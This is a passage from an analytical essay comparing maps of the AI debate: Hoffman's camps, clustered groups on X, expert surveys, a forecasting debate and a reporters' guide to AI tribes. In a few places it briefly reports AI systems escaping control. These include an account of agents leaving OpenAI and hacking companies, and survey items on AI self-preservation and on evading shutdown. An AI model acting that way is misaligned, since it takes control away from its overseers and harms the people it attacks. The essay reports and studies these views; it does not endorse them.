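Critics also point to Hoffman's investments in AI. Kirkus Reviews called the book's ideas "industry-friendly" and accused its authors of false dichotomies. When Hoffman discussed the prospects of AI companies in 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that he had "a vested interest in arguing each of these positions". He had answered this charge in the book's introduction, where he wrote that he invests in AI because he believes it can do great good, and that he watches for dangers because he wants it to succeed. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he is insincere, but a sincere investor can still be quicker to notice good news than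 bad. The introduction also describes groups as generally "adept at rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good", and that must include investors.

Hoffman's scheme splits Long's boosters into zoomers and bloomers, as Long had considered doing. Hoffman says bloomers stay "in dialogue with what could go wrong", and he told the Wharton audience he wanted all four camps involved because different perspectives lead to better outcomes. Bloomers are really different from zoomers only if they sometimes support restrictions in practice.

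In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models off the market over security concerns. Hoffman told Masters of Scale that this was broadly bad news, because the government seemed to be punishing one company instead of applying predictable rules. But he also said that it should intervene when necessary against major threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Anyone would expect an investor in Anthropic to criticize the decision, so his support for some intervention is better evidence that he means what he says about bloomers. A zoomer would probably have objected to any intervention.

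## Groups found in data

The mapmakers discussed so far chose their camps or axes first and then placed people on them. Others look for clusters in what many people say and name them afterwards. One project found five groups in posts on X (formerly Twitter). A survey of AI experts found two, but larger surveys suggest that many researchers don't fit neatly into either.

### How a program finds groups

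Suppose nine people estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. In k-means, one of the most common clustering methods, the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance. The program picks that many starting points, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each point to the average of the people assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. If the researcher asks for three groups, the program will normally return 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%. If the researcher asks for two, it will split the answers near the middle. Neither result shows that the answers are evenly spaced, with no larger gaps between the groups.

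Researchers can measure how well the groups fit by adding up the squared distance of each person from their group's average. For these nine people, the lowest possible total is 6,000 with one group, 1,500 with two, 600 with three and 350 with four. It reaches zero when everyone has a group of their own, so a better fit doesn't show that a larger number of groups is right. If four of the nine had said 10% and the other five 90%, two groups would already bring the total to zero and a third would improve nothing, which would be good evidence for two camps. Real opinions usually fall somewhere between these cases, so a careful researcher tries several numbers of groups and checks whether the same groups appear in a new sample.

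### Five groups on X

A software entrepreneur on a research fellowship tried to map the network of people who discuss AI on X. The author picked about 50 accounts by hand as sources of high-quality discussion, used data on who follows whom to add more, and ranked them by authority. In such rankings, an account scores highly if other high-scoring accounts follow it. To exclude people who were merely popular, an AI system scored each account's last 1,000 posts for relevance to AI. The author also removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers.

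The author then collected about 400,000 posts written since March 2023 by some 740 of the top accounts, an average of 536 per account. An AI system summarized each person's views on AI, and the author used these summaries to sort the accounts into five groups.

| Group | Main belief | What its members want |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic safety establishment | AI as capable as people will arrive in 5–10 years and could be catastrophic, but the problems are solvable | Strong institutions, testing and governance while development continues |
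| High p(doom) | Building superintelligence kills everyone by default | An immediate international moratorium |
| Frontier capability maximizers | Making models bigger works | Responsible developers getting to AGI first, fixing safety problems along the way |
| Open-source democratizers | A few closed laboratories controlling AI is a serious danger | Open models and data, with rules for uses of AI and not for the technology |
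| Paradigm skeptics | Language models lack basic parts of intelligence, and AGI is not close | Attention to present harms such as bias, exploited workers and environmental damage |

The first group includes people who both warn about AI and build it. They had no place on Long's map. The group excludes people who share their fear of catastrophe but want development to stop. None of the four three-sided maps has a separate camp for supporters of open models. The paradigm skeptics, however, combine a forecast with a concern. Someone who expects AGI within five years and worries most about biased hiring software would share the group's priorities but reject its main belief.

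The 50 starting accounts strongly influenced who could appear. An account that nobody in the growing network followed could not enter it, however much its owner wrote about AI. If the author had started with 50 illustrators, union organizers and civil rights lawyers, the links would have led to different people, and the program might have found several kinds of labor advocate and put everyone in the table above into a single group of technologists. The author acknowledged this, describing the subject as the "in-group" of the AI debate. The limit on followers also excluded Musk, Altman and Andreessen, three of the people journalists most often use to illustrate the two-sided labels.

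The method does not fix the number of groups at five. With four, the two groups that fear catastrophe might have merged, and with six, the paradigm skeptics might have split into those who doubt the technology and those who resent its effects.

The AI-written summaries are another weak point. Language models are trained on years of commentary about doomers, accelerationists and open-source advocates, so a model that condenses hundreds of posts into a paragraph may describe people in those terms even if their posts are more mixed. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, dealt with a similar problem in thousands of written survey answers. The researchers tried automated methods but found that coding the answers by hand, in repeated rounds, helped capture the full range of concerns.

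A colleague of the author looked beyond the in-group, using about 500,000 posts from Bluesky, a network popular with the American left, and 70,000 from Truth Social, which is popular with the right. GPT-5 extracted claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each network. The Bluesky claims were overwhelmingly negative, and the colleague struggled to find posts that clearly described AI as a force for good, even when searching manually. A large body of opinion is therefore nearly absent from the five groups, which include many critics of particular AI companies but no camp that simply dislikes AI.

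When a reader questioned the figures from this comparison, one of the two researchers called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and said it lacked the rigor for hard conclusions. The same caution applies to the five groups. They are a reasonable first guess about the AI debate on X, but nobody has yet shown that they would reappear if someone else chose the accounts.

### Two sets of beliefs among experts

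*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a questionnaire instead of posts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He had an AI system extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then turned the top nine into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He borrowed his definition of AGI from Bensinger's "STEM+ AI".

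Field found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI systems won't have goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and the risk of catastrophe is overstated. People with this view also tended to want AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

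| Statement | All respondents who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
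| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field writes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", but his analysis grouped the statements, not the people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much a society should pay to avoid extinction, went further and used the result to describe two polarized camps among experts. The data don't support that reading. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, a statement from the tool view, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, a statement from the agent view, so at least 20% agreed with both. These respondents may think the risks are real but exaggerated.

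Two beliefs can also be correlated without dividing people into groups. If support for regulation rose evenly with risk among the nine people with evenly spaced risk estimates, the two answers would be perfectly correlated, but there would still be no gap between camps. Field's correlations are much weaker. He counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

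The clearest division in the table is between safety researchers and everyone else, but the safety group was very small. Every average Field gives for it is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship on which he did the research. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, usually near the middle of the scale. The safety researchers were fairly close to both groups on whether AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation, the core belief of the agent view.

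Field argues that the disagreement arises because many skeptics don't know the arguments. He found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

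The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and safety researchers have to know these terms for their work. In a small test of his explanation, Field randomly assigned survey respondents to read one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and, as a comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little for him to say that the texts had caused the change. The test is weak, because a few minutes' reading can't replace familiarity with the subject, but it doesn't support the idea that hearing the arguments is enough to persuade skeptics.

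### Optimists who take extinction seriously

Larger surveys include fewer questions about beliefs but better show how many researchers hold mixed views. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

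Of the researchers surveyed, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48.4%, or a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Grace and colleagues concluded that a scale from optimism to pessimism is too simple to describe these views.

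Some of the mixture may come from the format. Someone with no idea what will happen could spread the 100% evenly over the outcomes, giving well over 5% to each extreme. That person would count as mixed but might just be unsure, like people who land in the middle of a quiz.

The answers on policy were spread out too. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

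About 27% of researchers wanted AI progress to continue at its speed at the time, while 5% wanted it much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. The two-sided labels best describe researchers at the ends of this scale, who made up only about a fifth of the total.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey, and a common suspicion is that people worried about extinction were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence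 that activists didn't produce the median. It doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and people who have barely thought about a question may not have stable answers.

How a question is asked also affects the answers. The extinction question got a median answer of 10% when it mentioned human inability to control AI, and 5% in the two versions about AI advances in general. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times apart depending on the format, with far lower numbers from those who saw examples of the odds of rare events. Some people who seem to be in opposing camps may therefore only have answered different questions.

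Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round of the survey were coming soon. Others have since reused the survey's extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for the audience of an event at Harvard. The audience's average before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The two averages are not directly comparable, because people who attend such an event are probably already interested in the risk, and because the organizers added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI progress and had respondents choose from ranges instead of giving any number.

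In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI systems the question word for word. It also asked them to choose the most likely cause from malicious use, a race to develop AI, accidents in organizations, and rogue AI. Researchers could usefully ask people this second question too, because the original does not distinguish Vera, who fears misalignment, from Noor, who fears misuse. The models' answers are weak evidence about opinion, because the models learned from text that includes many published risk estimates and may be repeating them.

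Most researchers who see some risk of extinction don't put it first. The UCL team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because people can think extinction is possible and still worry more about disinformation. Long's method of sorting people by their greatest worry would classify nearly all of these researchers as non-doomers, while a threshold of 5% would classify about half as doomers. AI Impacts points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own, so the 3% may be less reliable than the sample size suggests.

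Opinion on the speed of AI development may be moving towards caution. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten AI researchers said developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, 29% said they should, and roughly three in ten were in between. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of Grace's respondents preferred a slower pace. But the surveys asked different questions, and someone who rejects "as quickly as possible" might be content with the current speed.

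### Eight weeks of debate

A long and serious discussion should bring two camps closer together if they exist because people haven't listened to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven people concerned about AI, all experts in the field, and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and talked online and in video calls. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

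| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group moved by five points and the skeptics hardly moved, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Both groups agreed that AI would probably be better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be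 to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The researchers also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the skeptics worry more, because they gave little weight to theory but would respond to a demonstration. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry less. Yet the researchers expected one of these top questions to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair. The concerned group's own cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

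Progress in AI abilities was generally a weak crux, which may explain why major advances don't end the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If AI does solve one, experts in the second group will have reason to expect more of its abilities. But they can consistently keep the same risk estimate if, like the institute's skeptics, they expect very capable AI eventually and doubt the later steps towards catastrophe.

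The institute thought the disagreement partly reflected broader worldviews. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. It also trusted arguments with many steps more than the skeptics did.

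Readers disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suggested that it came from the subject, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another thought this didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that this one isn't good enough. The same reader added that the superforecasters had less at stake, whereas people in AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right. That is a fair point about bias, but a good record on questions that resolve within a few years may be weak evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

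The institute chose participants for their strongly opposed views, so their division doesn't show that the wider debate has two camps. It also warned that the groups "are not monoliths" and that members of each disagreed about which dangers were most likely. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 differed widely despite belonging to one camp, with estimates from 5% to 95%.

### Why two groups and five can both be right

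The last row of the table shows the same 22 people nearly agreeing. The two groups' estimates of a catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160, but their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%. The thousand-year question also covers more outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, so the longer period isn't the only reason the estimates are closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the result as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe. Clustering the participants by their answers to the 2100 question would produce two clear groups, while using the thousand-year question might well produce only one.

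Field's survey and the project on X differ in a similar way. All nine of Field's statements came from objections to AI safety, so his survey could measure little beyond how far people accept or reject its concerns. The posts on X also covered open models, the race between laboratories and present harms, so the project could separate people who would answer Field's statements similarly. On his questions, the high p(doom) group and the pragmatic safety establishment would probably both lean towards the agent view. Many paradigm skeptics and capability maximizers would lean towards the tool view, although the skeptics think AGI is far off and the maximizers are trying to build it.

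The number of groups also depends on how much detail the researcher wants. Some clustering methods start with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merge the two most similar groups, producing a tree. Stopping early leaves many small groups, which continued merging reduces to two large ones. If opinions on X formed such a tree, the two groups that fear catastrophe might merge before either joined the capability maximizers. Both five groups and two groups would accurately describe that tree. By contrast, McKinsey would have found four camps of employees whatever people thought, because the firm wrote the four descriptions in advance.

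The evidence for a main axis running from unconcerned to concerned is fairly good. Field found that the beliefs at each end go together, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the positions at the ends are hard to change. The evidence that experts form two separate camps along that axis is weak. A third of Grace's respondents were optimists who took extinction seriously, and at least a fifth of Field's respondents agreed with a statement from each side. The evidence for exactly five groups is weaker still, because it comes from one exploratory project.

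Experts also worry about subjects that the main axis leaves out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that five risks would each have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results even if people took pragmatic measures against them. The five were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentrated power, as well as environmental harm and inequality with unemployment. The list includes concerns of both the high p(doom) group and the paradigm skeptics, but the combined result can't show whether the same individuals share both. To find out how often they do, a researcher would have to ask about both in the same questionnaire.

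The two views Field found could help a politician a good deal in counting likely supporters of a worldwide halt. For a bill on publishing model weights, the politician would need to know about the open-source democratizers, whom Field's nine statements don't distinguish from anyone else.

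## The same eight people on every map

One way to compare the maps is to place the same people on each and see which of them it puts in different camps. This section uses eight people with well-known views: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Marc Andreessen and Arvind Narayanan. They make 28 pairs. A map with everyone in one camp would separate none of the pairs, while a map with a camp for each person would separate all 28 but be no simpler than a list of names.

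### What the eight have said

In MIRI's *The Problem*, Yudkowsky and his co-authors write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the anniversary of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares that September. It recounts how AI agents got out of OpenAI and onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and began hacking other companies in July.

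In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio called recent cybersecurity incidents a real-world preview of losing control of AI. A week later he told AFP that autonomous agents were the central threat (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He wants treaties, institutions and guardrails like those for nuclear arms. He also builds AI through LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop advanced AI that people can trust. It has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments.

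Amodei warns of a catastrophe while continuing to build stronger systems. One of Long's readers thought this was easily the most confusing position in the debate for the general public, whereas most people can follow Yudkowsky's.

Narayanan's forecast is very different. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They recommend making institutions more resilient and oppose drastic restrictions on the technology. The entries below for the other four are based on what they said in 2023, so those entries are the most likely to be out of date.

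| Person | Timeline | Risk of catastrophe | Main worry | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Perhaps 1–2 years, probably under 20 | Expected outcome | Misaligned superintelligence | A worldwide halt |
| Bengio | 3 to 30 years (2023) | Could become extreme | Agents that escape human control | Treaties and safer designs |
| Amodei | A few years | 10–25% | Misuse, misalignment and the power of AI companies | Continued development with rules |
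| LeCun | Not with today's designs | Very low | Overregulation | Step-by-step engineering |
| Mitchell | Not soon | Possible, but a low priority | Disinformation, bias and lost jobs | Attention to those harms first |
| Gebru | – | – | Harm by large technology companies | Power for the communities affected |
| Andreessen | – | Very low | Missing the benefits | Free markets and speed |
| Narayanan | Decades | – | Inequality, concentrated power and similar harms | Resilient institutions |

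A dash marks a question on which the statements used here give no clear answer.

### Where each map puts them

In the next table, an asterisk marks a placement made by the mapmaker or, for the two-sided label, by a writer who used it. The other placements are inferences from the statements above. Only 10 of the 40 cells have an asterisk, so the table is more useful for seeing how the maps work than for deciding where anyone belongs.

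| Person | Two-sided label | Long's three sides | *3 Quarks Daily* quadrants (horizon, risk appetite) | Hoffman's four camps | Five groups on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Doomer* | Doomer* | Near, low | Doomer | High p(doom) |
| Bengio | Doomer | Doomer* | Near, low | Doomer | Pragmatic safety |
| Amodei | Doomer* | No camp | Near, high | Bloomer | Pragmatic safety |
| LeCun | Accelerationist* | Booster* | Far, high | Zoomer | Open source |
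| Mitchell | Neither | Realist* | Far, low | Gloomer | Paradigm skeptics |
| Gebru | Neither | Realist* | Unknown, low | Gloomer | Paradigm skeptics |
| Andreessen | Accelerationist* | Booster* | Unknown, high | Zoomer | Capability maximizers |
| Narayanan | Neither | Realist | Far, high | Bloomer | Paradigm skeptics |

Amodei is a doomer only in a loose sense. *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people, including heads of AI labs, who think extinction is plausible enough to justify tradeoffs from people, such as Yudkowsky, who think it is highly probable. LeCun's asterisk comes from *An AI Realist Manifesto*, an essay that contrasts "AI builders" like him with the doomers and offers "a third more reasonable thing" in its subtitle.

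Placing people in the quadrants requires guessing how much risk each would accept. Amodei clearly accepts a lot, since he builds AI despite the odds of disaster he gives. The "high" for LeCun and Andreessen is less certain because, like the fictional Carl, they see little danger.

Hoffman's camps fit Bengio and Gebru badly. In an interview with the podcast Tech Stuff (2025), Hoffman said doomers want AI development to stop until someone can guarantee that every step will be positive. Bengio is developing AI and hasn't set that condition. Hoffman also described gloomers as resigned to AI, but Gebru isn't.

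*AI discourse analyzed* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025) describes the groups on X but doesn't list their members, so every placement is an inference. It does list each group's methods, which helps in placing people and organizations. Anthropic has a responsible scaling policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do, and it researches the inner workings of models. Both are among the methods listed for the pragmatic safety establishment.

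### Counting the pairs

A map separates two people if it puts them in different camps or fields, so someone it doesn't place isn't separated from anyone. The plain record of timelines and risk estimates has no camps, so it separates two people if their entries in the first table conflict. The last column below gives the most pairs a map with that many camps could separate, which it would do by spreading the eight people as evenly as possible.

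| Map | Camps or fields | Pairs separated | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided label | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Timelines and risk estimates | – | 13 | 28 |
| Long's three sides | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| *3 Quarks Daily* quadrants | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Hoffman's four camps | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Five groups on X | 5 | 24 | 25 |

The two-sided label separates only 6 pairs because it has no place for Mitchell, Gebru or Narayanan. Treating "neither" as a third group would raise that to 21, but the map would then have three camps, the third defined only by what its members are not. In the strict sense of "doomer", only Yudkowsky would qualify, and the label would separate just two pairs, Yudkowsky from LeCun and from Andreessen.

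The plain record does poorly for a different reason. It can hold finer distinctions than any list of camps, but only if people answer the questions. Gebru's main concern is who holds power over AI now, so she has no entry in either column and the record can't distinguish her from anyone. Bengio's range of 3 to 30 years overlaps with almost any forecast, and his warnings about the risk include no number to distinguish him from Amodei. Bensinger's chart avoids such gaps, but only for people who agree to fill it in.

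All six schemes separate four of the pairs: Yudkowsky and Bengio from LeCun and Andreessen. Few readers would need a map for that.

LeCun and Andreessen are the only pair separated by just one map, the groups on X, and even that separation is doubtful. LeCun goes with the open-source group because its list of methods includes publishing models such as Llama, which Meta released while he worked there. Andreessen goes with the capability maximizers because he wants speed above all, but he has also defended open models, and if he joined LeCun's group, no map would separate the two men. However, if Long is right that boosters generally expect AGI soon, Andreessen belongs on the near side of the quadrants, and that map would also separate him from LeCun, who is on the far side.

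No map separates Mitchell from Gebru. Mitchell's 2023 arguments were mostly about what the machines can and can't do, while Gebru's institute asks who builds them, who profits and who is allowed to say no. Someone could agree with Mitchell that chatbots are weaker than they look and still have no opinion about Gebru's demands. A map with an axis for how much power communities should have over technology would probably put the two some distance apart.

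The most useful distinctions are between people a newspaper reader might confuse. Yudkowsky and Bengio both warn that people are losing control of AI, and Bengio praised Yudkowsky's book. But a worldwide halt on Yudkowsky's terms might well prevent Bengio from building the advanced AI that LawZero exists to develop. Only the groups on X and the plain record separate the two. In the discussion of *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a reader complained that "doomers" covered everyone from people who want more research to people who want to shut everything down.

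### How many camps people can remember

The last column of the table shows that each extra camp helps less than the one before. With eight people, a third camp can separate five more pairs, a fourth three more, and a fifth one more. The groups on X separate the same number of pairs as Hoffman's camps, even though X has an extra group, because three of the eight people are among the paradigm skeptics.

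Each extra camp also adds a name to remember, and people sometimes forget even names that rhyme. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in January 2025, two days after *Superagency* came out, the investor Deven Parekh introduced Hoffman's four worldviews as "doomers, bloomers, zoomers, and boomers". Although Parekh had read the book that weekend, he then called Hoffman a boomer, and Hoffman had to correct him.

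Hoffman's perfect score also depends on how "gloomer" is defined. If gloomers have to be resigned, neither Mitchell nor Gebru has a camp, and his map separates only 12 pairs instead of 24. By contrast, placing Amodei with either the doomers or the boosters would raise the total for Long's map from 16 to 21.

### Neighbors by belief and by alliance

Some maps group people mainly by what they believe about AI and others by what they want done, so the same person can have different neighbors on each. LeCun thinks language models lack basic parts of intelligence, which is also the main belief of the paradigm skeptics on X. Grouping people by that belief would put him with Mitchell, Gebru and Narayanan, although he is next to Andreessen on policy. He was on Mitchell's team at the Munk Debate because the motion was about a belief.

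Long imagined another debate, on whether overregulating AI is currently a much bigger threat to humanity than underregulating it. He expected Andreessen and LeCun to agree, and Yudkowsky, Mitchell and Gebru to disagree. Yudkowsky and Gebru would therefore vote together on regulation, although they would oppose each other on whether AI might cause human extinction.

Such an alliance may be limited. Another of Long's readers pointed out that much alignment research aims to make AI controllable, so it could serve the powerful people whom realists fear. Gebru could side with Yudkowsky on strict rules and still object to the research his institute has promoted.

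Andreessen's opponents may look like a single group to him. The host of Tech Stuff suggested that Andreessen came to support Trump because he was scared of having gloomers and doomers in charge. Hoffman thought this was "partially true", and said the Biden administration had been hostile to large technology companies. Neither man was speaking for Andreessen, but the explanation fits his manifesto, which condemns ethics and safety researchers together. Someone deciding how to vote might need only a map with two sides, those who would slow him down and those who wouldn't.

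Bengio and Amodei agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that governments should act, and both the groups on X and the two-sided label put them together. Yet in October 2026 Bengio published an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei runs one of those companies, and recruits people by arguing that safety-minded researchers should be at the frontier. A journalist who knew only their risk estimates wouldn't see why they give young researchers opposite advice.

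### When people change their minds

In the same letter, Bengio wrote that for a long time he minimized colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time, which he now calls "motivated reasoning". After ChatGPT was released, he could no longer maintain that position.

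Bengio's old view resembled the one LeCun defended in 2023, so a map drawn before ChatGPT might have put them side by side. If Bengio moved into LeCun's camp on Long's map, he would be separated from Yudkowsky and no longer separated from LeCun or Andreessen. Three of his seven pairs would change, but the total number of separated pairs would drop only from 16 to 15, so a map can become badly wrong about one person while its total barely changes.

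Narayanan has moved too. He fit the book's description of a gloomer until he withdrew the distraction argument, and his preference for gradual adaptation now puts him closer to the bloomers. That places him near Amodei on Hoffman's map, even though Narayanan expects the technology to transform society over decades and Amodei expects it to do so within years.

Maps of positions hold up better than lists of people when someone changes their mind. When Bengio changed his, the position he left was still there, and LeCun still held it. A list that names people as examples of a camp needs a date, and the only date on most of the lists discussed here is the date of publication.

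### A different eight

The totals depend heavily on who the eight are. Three of them are industry critics who reject both of the two-sided labels, so those labels are bound to do badly. A different list might have Yudkowsky, Soares, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark on one side, and Andreessen, LeCun, Hoffman and e/acc's founder, Guillaume Verdon, on the other. The two-sided labels would separate 16 pairs of people on that list, the most that two labels can separate among eight people. Long's map would also separate 16, because nobody on that list is a realist. Even Hoffman would fit his label reasonably well, since he described a bloomer to Tech Stuff as "essentially an accelerationist" who also watches for dangers.

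Hoffman's map would separate 19 pairs in this second group, because he would have a camp to himself. That is only three more than the two-sided label separates, compared with 18 more in the first group. Someone could therefore make two labels look sufficient or hopeless by choosing which people to include.

Everyone in both groups has also spent years arguing about AI in public. One of Long's readers noted that people who think AI is neither very dangerous nor very promising find the subject less important and take less part in the debate, so they are missing from a list of participants. The reader gave the economist Robin Hanson as an exception. He thinks some form of AI will eventually matter enormously but expects smaller effects in the near term. Eight people drawn at random from the public would probably include several with no timeline, risk estimate or camp, who would be as hard to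 place on these maps as Gebru is on the plain record.

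## Whether journalists and participants changed how they talk

Even a map that distinguishes eight people's views well does the public little good if reporters never use it. Long wrote for a forum, Oldenburg and Papyshev for academics, and Hoffman for book buyers, but Michel Justen took his map directly to journalists.

### A guide for new AI reporters

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* began as a talk for people about to start covering AI. He works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which runs a fellowship for reporters. The written version covers events up to December 2025.

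Justen defines a tribe as a group of people who see AI as more than a new product or the subject of their day job, share core beliefs about it, feel camaraderie with others who hold those beliefs, and share some infrastructure, such as annual events, donors or online forums. He warns that knowing someone's tribe isn't enough to know exactly what they believe.

| Tribe | People he names | Main concerns |
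|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Yudkowsky, Hinton, Bengio | Catastrophe and, since 2023, job loss and concentrated power |
| Ethics and bias, or "Bluesky AI" | Gebru, Whittaker, Buolamwini | Bias, exploited data workers, copyright, energy and water use |
| e/acc | Verdon | Faster progress towards greater intelligence |
| Tech Right | Andreessen, David Sacks | American leadership and less regulation |
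| MAGA Base | Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene | Big Tech's power, lost jobs, child safety, family and religion |

He adds that fewer people identify with e/acc than at its peak in 2024, and that the Tech Right has absorbed its spirit. The guide's most useful addition is splitting Trump's supporters in two, since none of the earlier maps has a camp for people like Bannon.

Justen explains why he didn't call three other groups tribes. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" has become a standard view for others to compare theirs with, but nobody hosts conferences, lobbies or spends millions to promote it. Academic AI researchers lack a shared, passionate ideology about AI's future. China hawks are too incoherent a group, because nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China" and people use that goal to justify opposite policies, such as strict controls on chip exports for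 safety advocates and selling chips widely for the Tech Right.

Justen applies that last test unevenly. He says the AI safety tribe is bitterly divided over Anthropic. People around Yudkowsky regard the company as a hypocrite, while people around the foundation Open Philanthropy regard it as the cautious company that might save the day. He still counts them as one tribe because they share forums, events and a history. The guide is therefore mainly a map of how people are organized, and organizing costs money. Open Philanthropy has moved more than $530 million to work on risks from advanced AI. A widespread view without such a donor could fail to qualify as a tribe.

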